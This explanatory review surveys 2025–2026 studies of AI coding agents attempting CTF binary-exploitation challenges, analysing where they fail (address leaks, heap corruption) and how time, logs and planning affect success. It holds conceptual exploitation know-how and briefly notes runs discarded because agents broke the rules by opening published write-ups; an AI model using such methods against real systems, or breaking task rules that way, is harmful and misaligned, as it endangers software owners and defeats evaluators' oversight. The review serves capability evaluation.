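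The three groups were not equivalent, however, because teams chose how much autonomy to use and could change it from one challenge to the next. Teams able to build a working agent may have been more skilled to begin with, which would make autonomy look more effective than it was. The scoring may have made it look less effective. In 2025, autonomous or customised systems could earn a bonus of up to 25% for detailed records even if they solved nothing, so some teams had a reason to submit an unsuccessful agent.

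Solves also counted for only 30% of the score, while creativity counted for 50% and presentation for 20%, so some teams may have chosen an interesting design over the one most likely to find flags. Even so, participants in the classroom track generally preferred simple designs to complex groups of agents. In these simple designs, a model with tools reviewed its failures and tried again.

The two studies measured different kinds of human involvement, so their results are compatible. A person who must approve or carry out every step can slow an agent down, while one who steps in only when the agent is stuck may keep it from wasting the rest of its budget. It is hard to tell when an agent is stuck, especially if it keeps producing plausible intermediate results. Feedback from earlier failed attempts may sometimes show this without a person's help.

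The Brazilian team pwn de queijo declared its use of AI at the 2026 DEF CON qualifier as human-led. Its agents misled the team on one challenge by pursuing a false assumption, and helped on another by supplying a value that the players were missing. Players can usually test a proposed value by running the solution with it, but a false assumption may go unnoticed through several failed attempts if the team blames each failure on some other detail.

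In a multi-stage exploit, an agent might correctly calculate where a library is in memory but misunderstand when the program releases the memory block that the exploit depends on. The correct address could then make the team more confident in a plan that will not work. A player who separately checks when the program releases the block can find the error before the team spends more time on the later stages.

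## Where agents fail in binary exploitation: a study of 28 challenges

Scoreboards and players' accounts rarely record how far a failed attempt got. Fujiwara and colleagues at Ricerca Security recorded this for two agents and presented the results as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Both agents found the bug in nearly every challenge, but one solved only 39% of the challenges and the other 57%. In most failures, the agent never leaked an address. The agents solved many of the challenges they had previously failed when the researchers gave them more time or the logs of their earlier failures.

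### How the study worked

The researchers gathered 28 pwn challenges from 11 public competitions held between September 2025 and March 2026. They tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.3. All 11 competitions took place after both models' training cutoffs, so the models were unlikely to have seen the programs or their write-ups. Both agents received the same instructions, which described the setup, a recommended workflow and the goal.

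Each vulnerable program ran in one container and the agent worked in another, so the agent had to attack the program remotely over a private network, as players do in a competition. The flag was random, so the agent could not have memorised it. Each agent had up to three 60-minute attempts at each challenge. The researchers discarded runs in which the agent broke the rules, for example by opening a published write-up.

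Two people with at least five years' experience of binary exploitation read the agent's logs for each failed run. They independently identified the last of the five stages, from discovery to goal, that the agent had completed, and settled disagreements by discussion. Fujiwara and colleagues do not report how often the two disagreed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the labels are.

### Results by stage

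In the table, the first number in each pair is for Claude Code and the second is for Codex CLI. A challenge counts towards a stage if at least one of the agent's runs completed that stage.

| Category | Challenges | Found the bug | Proved it | Leaked an address | Built a primitive | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, excluding heap | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
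| Heap | 7 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| Kernel | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engine | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Virtual machine escape | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Total | 28 | 27 / 26 | 26 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 12 / 19 | 11 / 16 |

The poster labels the heap challenges as a subset of the challenges on ordinary programs, but the totals add up only if the two rows don't overlap.

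Both agents did well on ordinary programs but badly on the heap, the memory that a program allocates and releases as it runs. They solved more kernel challenges than the researchers expected, given kernel exploits' reputation for difficulty. Whenever an agent leaked an address in a kernel challenge, it solved the challenge. Neither agent solved a JavaScript engine challenge, although each built a primitive in one.

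With only 28 challenges, the 95% confidence interval for the overall solve rate is about 24% to 58% for Claude Code and about 39% to 73% for Codex CLI. These ranges overlap, so the study is weak evidence about which agent is better, and the results for single categories are even weaker evidence.

### The stage arithmetic

Dividing each of Claude Code's totals by the one before it gives the share of challenges that got through each stage:

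27/28 × 26/27 × 15/26 × 12/15 × 11/12 = 11/28

The factors are 96%, 96%, 58%, 80% and 92%, and the lowest is for leaking an address. If the stages happened in order, Claude Code proved the bug but failed to leak an address in 11 of its 17 failures.

If Claude Code had never failed at the leak and its success rates at the other stages had stayed the same, it would have solved about 19 challenges instead of 11. If it had instead never failed to build a primitive, it would have solved only about 14. The estimate of 19 is probably too high, because challenges with a difficult leak are likely to have difficult later stages too.

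The same calculation for Codex CLI gives:

26/28 × 26/26 × 18/26 × 19/18 × 16/19 = 16/28

The answer is correct only because the intermediate numbers cancel, whatever their values. The factor 19/18 is greater than 100%, so it cannot be a success rate. The method assumes that an agent must leak an address before it can build a primitive, but Codex CLI did not always leak one first. In the heap category, it leaked an address in three challenges and built a primitive in four, so in at least one challenge it gained some control over memory without leaking an address.

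Each count also combines up to three runs. An agent could leak an address in one run and build a primitive in another, and the challenge would count towards both stages even though no single run achieved both. This could have happened with Claude Code too, so its 80% for building primitives, which is a share of challenges, may not describe a typical run.

Counting how often a leak accompanied a solve is safer, because the count doesn't depend on the order of the stages. Claude Code solved 11 of the 15 challenges in which it leaked an address, and Codex CLI solved 16 of 18. Neither agent solved a challenge without leaking an address.

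Both agents leaked addresses more reliably on ordinary programs than in the other categories. On ordinary programs, Claude Code leaked an address in all 9 challenges where it had proved the bug, and Codex CLI did so in 9 of 10. In the other categories combined, Claude Code succeeded in 6 of 17 and Codex CLI in 9 of 16. The agents evidently knew how to leak an address, but they had trouble when they first had to arrange memory they couldn't easily observe, which is often necessary on the heap and in a kernel.

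### Skipped stages and unnoticed heap corruption

Fujiwara and colleagues describe two common patterns in the failed runs and give an example of each. They do not count how many runs followed each pattern.

In one pattern of failure, the agent tried to go straight from the bug to the final goal. For example, Codex CLI exploited a use-after-free flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, to overwrite a function pointer, which let it choose where the program jumped next. But the program's code was at a random address, and the agent had not leaked an address, so it had no valid value to put in the pointer. The program crashed, and the agent had to redesign the exploit from the beginning and ran out of time.

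Taking control of a pointer before leaking an address can work. The players who solved Jukebooox at DEF CON did it in that order, then used the same flaw to leak the address they needed. Codex CLI's mistake was to build the last part of the exploit without a plan for getting the address it depended on.

In the other pattern, an early stage damaged something that a later stage needed. A memory allocator keeps a list of free blocks and often stores parts of that list inside the blocks. In one heap challenge, triggering the bug caused another part of the program to write encrypted data over a free block, which destroyed the part of the list stored there. Claude Code triggered the bug correctly, but because the allocator was then broken, its attempts to leak an address or write to memory failed. Claude Code never identified the cause and kept repeating the same approach.

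This failure is hard to diagnose because the program may not crash until several steps after the damage occurs, in code that has nothing wrong with it. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest giving agents a way to inspect the allocator's records after each stage. They note that the agents exploited many types of bug, and conclude that hidden state in the running program is a bigger obstacle than the type of vulnerability.

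A case from outside the study supports this. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent attacking the Linux kernel that needed to refill a freed block of memory with its own data. It tried two kinds of data, but the kernel keeps both in areas separate from that block, so neither could occupy it. After a person explained how the kernel's allocator was arranged and named a suitable kind of data, the agent made progress, and the finished exploit succeeded in the kernelCTF competition. The agent knew the general technique but couldn't tell that the data it chose wouldn't work in this kernel.

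Claude Code's repeated attempts also resemble a weakness that Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues called plan persistence in an earlier study of 24 reverse-engineering challenges. They also found that agents trusted their observations too much. Both habits would make silent corruption harder to notice.

Tool errors seem to have mattered less. Claude Code sometimes invented the locations of scripts for Ghidra, a program-analysis tool, and Codex CLI sometimes called system tools that weren't installed. Neither error was related to the number of tools listed in the instructions.

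### More time and logs from failed attempts

The researchers ran two further experiments on challenges that the agents had failed. In one, they raised the time limit from 60 to 120 minutes per attempt. Claude Code's total of solved challenges rose from 11 to 16, and Codex CLI's rose from 16 to 23, or 82% of the set. The hardest heap and kernel challenges remained unsolved.

The extra time may not explain all of the improvement. The agents appear to have made new attempts at the failed challenges, and some of these might have succeeded within an hour. Fujiwara and colleagues don't report a matching set of new 60-minute attempts, which would separate the effect of more time from the effect of trying again.

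Repeated runs alone can make a large difference to how many tasks an agent completes. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave Codex with GPT-5.6 three independent runs at each of 20 exploitation tasks. It completed an average of 11.7% of the tasks with one run, 20% with two and 25% with three.

Another benchmark gives more reason to doubt that time was the main factor for Claude Code. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) tested the same combination of Claude Code and Opus 4.6 on 898 tasks drawn from bugs in real software. In a single attempt of up to six hours per task, it produced about 15 exploits, nearly all in the first 30 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was not publicly available, was still producing new exploits well after two hours. The benefit of extra time therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on the targets, since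 CTF challenges are smaller and always have a solution.

In the other experiment, the researchers chose eight of the hardest challenges and gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. Across both agents, the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, with five new solves. If each agent again had three attempts per challenge, successes rose from one in 48 attempts to about 12 in 48. Agents tend to do slightly better on a second try at challenges chosen because they failed them before, but this is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

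Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the improvement to corrected strategies. An agent that can see an approach has failed three times has good reason to try another. The logs also save work, because they may contain the bug's location, a reliable way to trigger it and notes on the program's memory layout. Testing agents with only those facts, and no record of failed approaches, would show how much of the gain came from changing the plan.

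### Whether address randomisation is still a barrier

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that ASLR and PIE, which randomise addresses, remain effective barriers to language-model agents, even with more time. The 60-minute results support the conclusion that these protections are effective barriers, since most failures happened before the agent leaked an address. The 120-minute results are harder to reconcile with the claim that the protections remain effective when agents have more time.

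Codex CLI failed 12 challenges in the original test and had leaked an address in only two of them. With more time, it solved seven of the 12, including at least five of the ten where it had never leaked an address. It therefore overcame randomisation, or whatever else had stopped it, in at least half of those ten. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only one such challenge for Claude Code, because it had leaked an address in four of the challenges it failed.

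The study also did not test the agents with randomisation switched off, so it cannot show how many more challenges they would have solved. Some of the heap failures might have happened anyway, because a damaged allocator also prevents an agent from building a primitive. Fujiwara and colleagues say that extra intermediate steps impair agents disproportionately, but they did not compare the agents with people, who also find those steps hard.

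Wang and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They first tested the models with protections off, then turned on standard protections and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved without protections | Still solved with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |

The protections stopped most of every model's exploits, but a larger share of the strongest models' exploits still worked. Some of these working exploits did not need to leak a full address, because they changed only the predictable part of a pointer or guessed the few unknown bits. The protections also included stack canaries and a browser sandbox, so the table does not isolate the effect of address randomisation. Since the researchers reran only successful tasks, some of the losses may be ordinary variation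 between runs.

Wijayadi and colleagues found a similarly steep drop when they rebuilt 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding stack canaries, PIE and other standard protections. Codex still triggered the bug in 15 but completed only two exploits. In one, it worked out the memory layout from addresses in the program's diagnostic messages. In the other, it connected repeatedly until it correctly guessed what remained uncertain. Wijayadi and colleagues caution that variation between runs and technical faults also contributed to the drop.

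Randomisation and the protections used with it therefore still defeat most attempts. But given a second hour, one of the study's own agents solved most of the challenges it had failed, so the claim that these protections defeat most attempts even with extended time is too strong.

### Stage results from other benchmarks

No one appears to have repeated the study on the same challenges, but several benchmarks from 2026, most of which include newer models, also separate triggering a bug from exploiting it. Their results all show a large gap between the two, but differ on whether the leak is the main cause.

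The closest comparison is *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, in which Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored address leaks separately from other primitives. In each of their 25 Linux tasks, the agent received a description of a known kernel bug and the patch that fixed it. To pass a leak task, the agent had to report the true starting address of the kernel's code. It had one run of up to 200 tool calls per task.

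Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 6 of the 9 leak tasks and 8 of the 16 others, so leaks were not its weakest point. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the leak tasks and 3 of the others. But in the Ricerca study, Codex CLI leaked addresses in more challenges than Claude Code did. Which agent does better seems to depend on the tasks and the harness. Old kernel bugs also have public write-ups that the models may have learned from, whereas Fujiwara and colleagues chose challenges too new for the models to have learned from write-ups.

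The wider gap between triggering a bug and completing the task reappeared. Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed kernel fault in 21 of the 25 tasks but completed 14, and GPT-5.3-Codex caused one in 17 but completed 3. When Jang and colleagues supplied a working trigger for the bug, Opus 4.6 completed 23. A trigger can show which memory objects matter and the order in which to create them, so this result fits the view that hidden state is a large part of the difficulty.

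*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used a more detailed scale for 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The study left on V8's own sandbox, which confines a corrupted engine to one region of memory. Address leaks come later on this scale than in the Ricerca study, because an agent usually needs limited control inside the sandbox before it can learn anything about memory outside it. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per bug.

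GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the bugs and built a primitive inside the sandbox for 13. It gained a leak or another ability outside the sandbox for only two, and did not complete an exploit in the main test. Mythos Preview triggered 37, built a primitive inside the sandbox for 35, gained a leak or other ability outside it for 21, and completed 18 exploits.

Lee and Brumley say that Mythos Preview shows no boundary between these stages, but they calculate this only over the 21 bugs for which it had already got outside the sandbox. Across all 35 bugs where it had a primitive inside, it got outside in 60%, its lowest rate at any stage. That is close to Claude Code's 58% at the leak stage in the Ricerca study. The two stages are only loosely comparable, since getting outside the sandbox involves more than a leak, but even the strongest model in the test did worst at a similar point.

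*CyberBinGym* covers the newest models. Wijayadi and colleagues gave each agent 100 pairs of compiled programs, one with a real bug and the other with that bug fixed, but no source code. The table compares the results with those of the other two studies that measured complete exploits.

| Source | Agent or model | Triggered the bug | Completed an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujiwara and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 26 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
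| Fujiwara and colleagues | Codex CLI, GPT-5.3 | 26 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Lee and Brumley | GPT-5.5 | 27 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Lee and Brumley | Mythos Preview | 37 of 41 | 18 of 41 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

A CTF author makes sure that a challenge has a solution, but many real bugs can only crash a program, so the lower exploitation rates in *CyberBinGym* don't mean that the newer models are worse. Of the 100 programs, 22 were exploited by at least one agent and so were certainly exploitable. Claude Code got no further than a crash in 13 of those 22.

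Wijayadi and colleagues place the main difficulty in getting from corrupting memory to gaining useful control over it. Their original builds lacked the full set of protections, so exploits probably required a leak less often than in the Ricerca challenges. A large gap still remained, which suggests that easier leaks alone would not make agents reliable at exploitation.

### Why scoreboards show more solves

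The study's results look much worse than those reported from competitions in the same months. Researchers at the University of Warwick said models had solved all but one of the pwn challenges in the DiceCTF qualifier. They also thought models had become good at standard heap challenges and browser exploitation. In the study, Claude Code solved no heap challenges, Codex CLI solved two of seven, and neither solved a JavaScript engine challenge.

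Both accounts can be accurate because they define a solve differently. A scoreboard marks a challenge as solved if any team solves it by any means. The study counts a solve only if one particular agent succeeds at least once in three one-hour attempts, with no human help. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a challenge in one attempt, it has a 14% chance of solving it in three. But if 20 teams each make three such attempts, the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 95%. The real figure would be lower, because teams use the same few models, which tend to fail in the same ways.

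Rare lucky runs are unlikely to explain the results at BSidesSF, where Include Security reported at least 25 solves for every challenge. Include Security's near-perfect entry also used Claude Code with Opus 4.6, one of the two combinations in the study. The most likely reason for the difference is that the BSidesSF challenges were easier. Without solve counts for DiceCTF, nobody can tell whether models solved its pwn challenges routinely or only once or twice.

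Competition teams also had more time. The DiceCTF qualifier lasted 24 hours. In the study, Codex CLI went from 57% to 82% when its time limit rose from one hour to two.

Teams could also pass information from one attempt to the next, as the winning system at BSidesSF did between its agents. The experiment with failed logs is the nearest controlled test of that idea for pwn. Agents saw only their own logs, but their success rate on hard challenges rose from 2% to 26%. A team that reuses findings from failed runs could therefore do far better than one that restarts each agent from scratch.

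## What the results show about planning across stages

In most of the failures that Fujiwara and colleagues recorded, the agent had found the bug but never leaked an address. The agents may have planned badly, been unable to see the program's memory, run out of time, or depended on write-ups they remembered. Studies that change one of these conditions suggest that planning and hidden memory state both matter, and that a larger time budget helps some models much more than others. Remembered write-ups explain less about why agents stall before leaking an address.

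### Four explanations and their predictions

An agent plans badly if it starts one stage without checking that an earlier stage can supply what it needs. Giving the agent the stages in order should fix this. A debugger, which pauses a running program and displays its memory, would help less, because the agent would not know what to look for.

An agent with a sound plan may still fail because it can't see the program's state. The code shows how a program requests and releases memory, but not which blocks are free at a given moment. A debugger would show this, so it should help most with heap exploits.

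If the token or time budget is the main limit, success should rise steadily as the budget grows, because failed runs would have been still making progress when they stopped. If agents rely on remembered write-ups, they should do badly on new challenges however long they run. They should also have trouble finding the bug in those challenges, since a write-up describes both the bug and the exploit.

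| Explanation | Stages supplied | Debugger added | More time or attempts | Unfamiliar challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planning | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain from longer runs | Worse if the stages are unusual |
| Hidden state | Small gain | Large gain, mostly on the heap | Some gain if the agent inspects memory | Little change |
| Small budget | Some gain from fewer wasted steps | Some gain if it saves steps | Large, steady gain | Slower, but similar success |
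| Remembered write-ups | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain | Much worse, even at finding the bug |

These explanations lead to some of the same predictions. For example, a list of stages would help both an agent that plans badly and one that has no write-up to remember. More than one explanation can also apply to the same failure.

### Giving agents the stages

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) varied who divided an attack into stages. In two scenarios, agents had to move from machine to machine through a simulated company network. An expert supplied the stages in one mode, and the model wrote its own in another. In a third, the model received only the goal and what it could observe from the first machine. The researchers took the best run for each combination and asked five language models to diagnose what had limited it.

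In the first scenario, the judges mostly blamed badly executed commands when the expert had supplied the stages. When the four main models wrote their own stages, at least four of the five judges blamed planning in every case, as the planning explanation predicts.

In the second scenario, the expert's stages did not remove the problem. The judges mainly blamed planning or poor recovery from failure, and no agent reached the last three of the ten stages. The agents often assumed, without checking, that a password or permission would work. These diagnoses are weak evidence because the researchers did not compare them with human judgments and studied only one selected run per combination.

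*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) builds the division of work into the harness. An agent called the auto-prompter first explores the challenge and writes the initial instructions for a planner agent. The planner then chooses tasks and gives them to executor agents one at a time. Each executor starts with an empty history and returns only a summary, so long tool output does not fill the planner's context window.

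The researchers also ran the system without the planner and without the auto-prompter. The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NYU CTF Bench, converted from percentages into numbers of solves. It includes two single-agent systems: the benchmark's original agent and EnIGMA.

| System | All challenges, out of 200 | Pwn, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 26 | 3 |
| EnIGMA | 27 | 7 |
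| D-CIPHER | 38 | 5 |
| D-CIPHER without planner | 28 | 3 |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 44 | 11 |

Removing the planner reduced total solves by ten but pwn solves by only two, and the pwn difference could easily be due to chance. Removing the auto-prompter more than doubled the pwn solves. In one challenge, an encoded string misled the auto-prompter, which then sent the other agents in the wrong direction. In two others, it learned almost nothing about the program, so its instructions were of little use. An early plan based on a wrong idea of the program can therefore do harm, because every later stage inherits the mistake.

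In two more pwn challenges, the system failed even though the auto-prompter described the right strategy. The benefit of planning also disappeared when a weaker model carried out the plan. When Udeshi and colleagues kept Sonnet as the planner but used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the executor, the pair solved 13% of the full set, about the same as the 14% that Sonnet solved with no planner.

Dividing the work can also lose information. D-CIPHER failed a cryptography challenge that EnIGMA solved with the same model, GPT-4o, because each new executor had to re-examine files from the previous one and eventually made errors. Information could also be lost after an address leak. If the program restarts after one executor leaks an address, the next executor usually needs the method for leaking it rather than the old value.

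Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested planning more directly in *PwnGPT*, using 19 pwn challenges to examine four abilities separately: analysing basic information about the program, locating the bug, constructing the exploit chain and writing the code. For the chain test, experts gave the model the program's protections, the vulnerable function and any existing code fragments it would need. GPT-4o still produced a correct chain for only 9 of the 19 challenges, although it wrote suitable code for its chains in 17. o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, produced 14 correct chains.

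GPT-4o's result is good evidence of a planning problem, because the model could write the code and had the facts that experts considered essential. o1-preview's result suggests that better reasoning reduces the problem. Both models date from 2024, so neither figure describes current agents.

PwnGPT extracts the important parts of the program, prompts the model for an exploit, then runs the exploit and returns any errors for correction. With this method, o1-preview's solves rose from 5 to 11 and GPT-4o's from 4 to 7. But the experts who marked the exploits ignored some errors, including wrong distances between items on the stack, so some of the exploits counted as solves would not have run without repairs.

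The gain also came partly from removing irrelevant code, so it does not measure planning alone. It provides little evidence about address leaks, because only one of the 19 programs had PIE enabled. For that program, PwnGPT's first step did not extract the library code fragments that the exploit needed.

### Debuggers and hidden memory state

EnIGMA, an agent from 2024, gave models tools that keep a session open between turns. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) lists these tools as a debugger and a connection to a remote server, alongside commands for decompiling programs. With the debugger, a model could pause a program, inspect its memory and then choose its next step, which is difficult if each command must finish before the model receives any output.

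EnIGMA raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pwn solves from 3 with the original NYU agent to 7, while the model's total across all categories rose only from 26 to 27. That fits the hidden-state explanation, under which a debugger should help most on challenges that depend heavily on memory. But GPT-4o gained only one pwn solve and GPT-4 Turbo gained none. Besides the debugger, EnIGMA added worked examples and summaries of long output, so the debugger may not have caused the gain.

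The best D-CIPHER configuration solved 11 pwn challenges without any interactive tools, so many of the older challenges in the set evidently don't require an agent to watch memory while the program runs. An agent with a debugger installed may also be unable to use it. In one D-CIPHER run, the agent wrote a script to control a debugger, could not fix the errors caused by missing software, and failed the challenge.

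The heap results are stronger evidence for hidden state. None of the four models Peng and colleagues tested could build a chain for either heap challenge, even with the experts' information, and PwnGPT solved neither challenge with any model. The researchers conclude that the models did not understand how a computer manages memory, and they plan to let PwnGPT examine the stack and heap directly.

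GPT-5's multi-step attack on the snakeCTF cipher also fits this explanation, because the model had access to everything it needed. The most direct test would be to compare a current agent with and without a debugger on the same heap challenges, but no study appears to have done this.

### More tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examined how token budget affects performance on 71 CTF challenges. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, each made five attempts at every challenge, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The harness reported whether a submitted flag was correct but gave no hints about partial progress. All ten models were still improving at the token limit.

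The test for "still improving" was not strict, however. McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget, from 25 to 50 million tokens, and set the threshold at a gain in success rate of one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points for a doubling. Each model made 355 attempts, so two extra successes were enough to pass. The result shows that success had not levelled off, but it does not show that another 50 million tokens would solve many more challenges.

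Newer models also solved harder challenges than older ones within the same budget, used fewer tokens on the challenges they solved, and solved them more consistently. This suggests that budget wasn't the only limit, since models with equal budgets would otherwise have done about equally well. Better planning could explain the differences, but so could better knowledge of exploitation or better use of tools. The published results don't separate pwn from other categories.

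An agent that runs out of budget may have failed for another reason. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one unnamed model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, yet a much larger limit barely improved its success rate. In the D-CIPHER tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually failed by reaching the cost limit, while most other models gave up before reaching it. Successful runs took fewer rounds than failed ones, either because the agents solved only the easier challenges or because success depended on finding the right approach early.

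Kassianik and colleagues isolated the effect of budget on Cybench results by checking which completed runs would have succeeded under a lower limit. The comparison is fair because nothing else about a run changes. The benefit of a higher limit varied widely.

### Why more attempts can help without better planning

Suppose an exploit has five stages and an agent completes each with a probability of 60%. Its chance of finishing all five in one attempt is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With three complete attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

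1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)³ ≈ 22%

If the agent saves its progress and can try each stage up to three times, the chance becomes:

(1 − 0.4³)⁵ ≈ 72%

The agent succeeds more often because one failure no longer forces it to start again, not because it has improved at any stage. This calculation assumes that a failed try leaves the earlier stages intact. On the heap, a failed try can damage memory that a later stage needs, so the real gain may be smaller.

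Retries can also make up for choosing the wrong approach. For example, if an agent can carry out any of four approaches but only one would work, choosing at random each time gives it a 25% chance of success on the first attempt and a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four. If it remembers which approaches have failed, it is certain to succeed by the fourth attempt. An agent that notices in advance that three of the approaches lack the address leak they need can succeed on the first attempt.

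After four attempts, an agent that only learns from failure looks as good as one that plans ahead. First-attempt results distinguish the two better, if neither agent has seen a write-up. Agents improved greatly when Fujiwara and colleagues gave them the logs of failed attempts. This is consistent with agents eliminating bad approaches, but it does not show that they could have foreseen the failures.

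Retries don't help if the agent keeps making the same mistake. Peng and colleagues returned errors to qwen-plus, one of Alibaba's models, in 30 attempts to repair failed exploits. The model corrected its code enough to get three broken programs to run, but it could not correct its plan and never made an unworkable exploit work.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. They left out the CTF tasks but included three other benchmarks where, as in CTFs, the agent's environment keeps its state. On these, ten short attempts solved only 3 to 6 percentage points more tasks at the highest budget and had no advantage at most lower budgets. On two question-answering benchmarks, the gain was 19 to 28 points. Long attempts seem more useful when an agent can build on its earlier work, as it can in pwn, although nobody tested that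 directly.

### Where progress stops in longer attacks

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents got in ten challenges, each run on a complete virtual machine. It used a public write-up of each challenge to define checkpoints, such as recovering a password, getting a first shell or gaining administrator rights. One language model summarised the log of a run, and another marked which checkpoints the agent had reached. On a sample of runs, these marks agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

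The DeepRed benchmark tested ten models three times on every challenge, with up to 60 steps per run. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The next four models, MiniMax-M1, Devstral 2512, MiMo-V2 Flash and Palmyra X5, completed between 20% and 22%, and the weakest, Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so these figures do not measure what the strongest agents of 2026 could do.

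Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. Some then repeated failing commands or started over, and others got into the target machine as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to become administrator. Agents rarely saved intermediate results, even though the attacking machine kept its files throughout the run. Since progress usually slowed long before the 60-step limit, more steps alone would probably not have fixed these failures.

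Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. MiMo-V2 Flash used almost twice as many as GPT-5.1 Codex Max but completed far fewer checkpoints. Every five steps, the harness also reminded each agent to reflect on its progress and make a plan. The agents still got stuck, but no comparison left the reminders out, so it is unclear whether they helped.

### Familiar and unfamiliar challenges

In DeepRed, agents did best when a common web flaw led to a common way of becoming administrator, and worst when they had to find something unusual. This is consistent with agents relying on familiar patterns. But scores were low even though every challenge had a public write-up that the models might have seen in training. Knowing about similar attacks, or even having seen the solution, evidently did not guarantee that an agent could carry out the attack.

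The lower scores on live challenges in CTFusion also fit the write-up explanation, though the live challenges may have been harder. The explanation is more difficult to reconcile with the results from Fujiwara and colleagues, where agents found almost all the bugs even though the challenges were newer than the models' training data. If missing write-ups had been the main problem, the agents should have struggled to find the bugs too.

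Write-ups could still matter indirectly. A model may have learned general methods for leaking an address from ordinary programs but seen fewer examples for the heap or a JavaScript engine. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) used rewritten versions of five security exercises to reduce bias from familiar material. Comparing a model's results on each exercise and its rewritten version would be a good test of recall, because the bug and the stages could stay the same while the code looked different.

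### What would show real planning

An agent shows foresight if, before building a stage that uses an address, it recognises that it will need to obtain one. Codex CLI failed to do this in the QuickJS challenge. Planning ahead would have meant looking for a leak first, or triggering the bug in a way that allowed one later. The order of actions in the log can show whether an agent planned ahead, even if it never finishes the exploit.

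The other sign of planning across stages is revising an early choice after a late failure. Lohrasbi and colleagues count a change as meaningful adaptation if the agent drops a failed assumption, checks a missing requirement, gathers evidence that distinguishes between two explanations, or adopts a different strategy. Trying the same idea with another tool or a slightly different command does not count.

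By that standard, the agents in their study seldom adapted. In the first scenario, the judges found no meaningful adaptation in 5 of 20 judgments when an expert supplied the stages, 15 of 20 when the model wrote them, and all 20 when it worked alone. In one exception, a run by Claude Opus 4.5 failed to extract passwords from a machine, switched to trying common passwords across many accounts, and completed the objective.

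Wijayadi and colleagues note that in binary exploitation, when the first bug only crashes a program, an agent may still succeed by examining related code and finding a way to gain more control, sometimes through a separate bug. An agent that keeps trying to improve the original crash would be much less likely to succeed.

### Is planning a separate weakness?

Agents can have the necessary facts and skills and still combine them badly, as GPT-4o did in the chain test. This is the best evidence that planning is a separate problem. Greater speed or a larger context window would not necessarily correct such mistakes.

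There is also good evidence that the weakness shrinks as models improve and agents get more time. OpenAI's o1-preview built more correct chains than GPT-4o, newer models solve harder CTF challenges within the same budget, and Codex CLI solved most of the pwn challenges it had failed once it had a second hour. Such large improvements would be surprising if planning were a fixed limit of language models.

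The two views are compatible. Agents make planning errors, but how much those errors hurt performance depends on how soon the agent can notice them and how many chances it has to recover. On ordinary programs, a crash often reveals the mistake, and the agent can easily try again. On heap challenges, where agents have done worst, the agent may not be able to tell a bad plan from a good one that failed because of corrupted memory. This makes the effects of planning and hidden state hardest to separate on those challenges.

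### One bug or several

Most of the PwnGPT evidence, and probably most of the pwn results for EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, concerns stages built on a single bug. One exception is the NYU challenge unlimited_subway, which D-CIPHER solved without its auto-prompter. The player reads the stack canary through a function that can access any memory, then uses a separate overflow to redirect the program. Both flaws are in the same program, so the agent did not have to cross a security boundary between them.

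DeepRed and the network study by Lohrasbi and colleagues provide more evidence about attacks that combine several weaknesses. An agent must use what it gains from one, such as a password or a user account, to reach the next. But these attacks mainly use web flaws, configuration errors and stolen credentials, so they don't show whether an agent could take control of a program's memory several times in a row.

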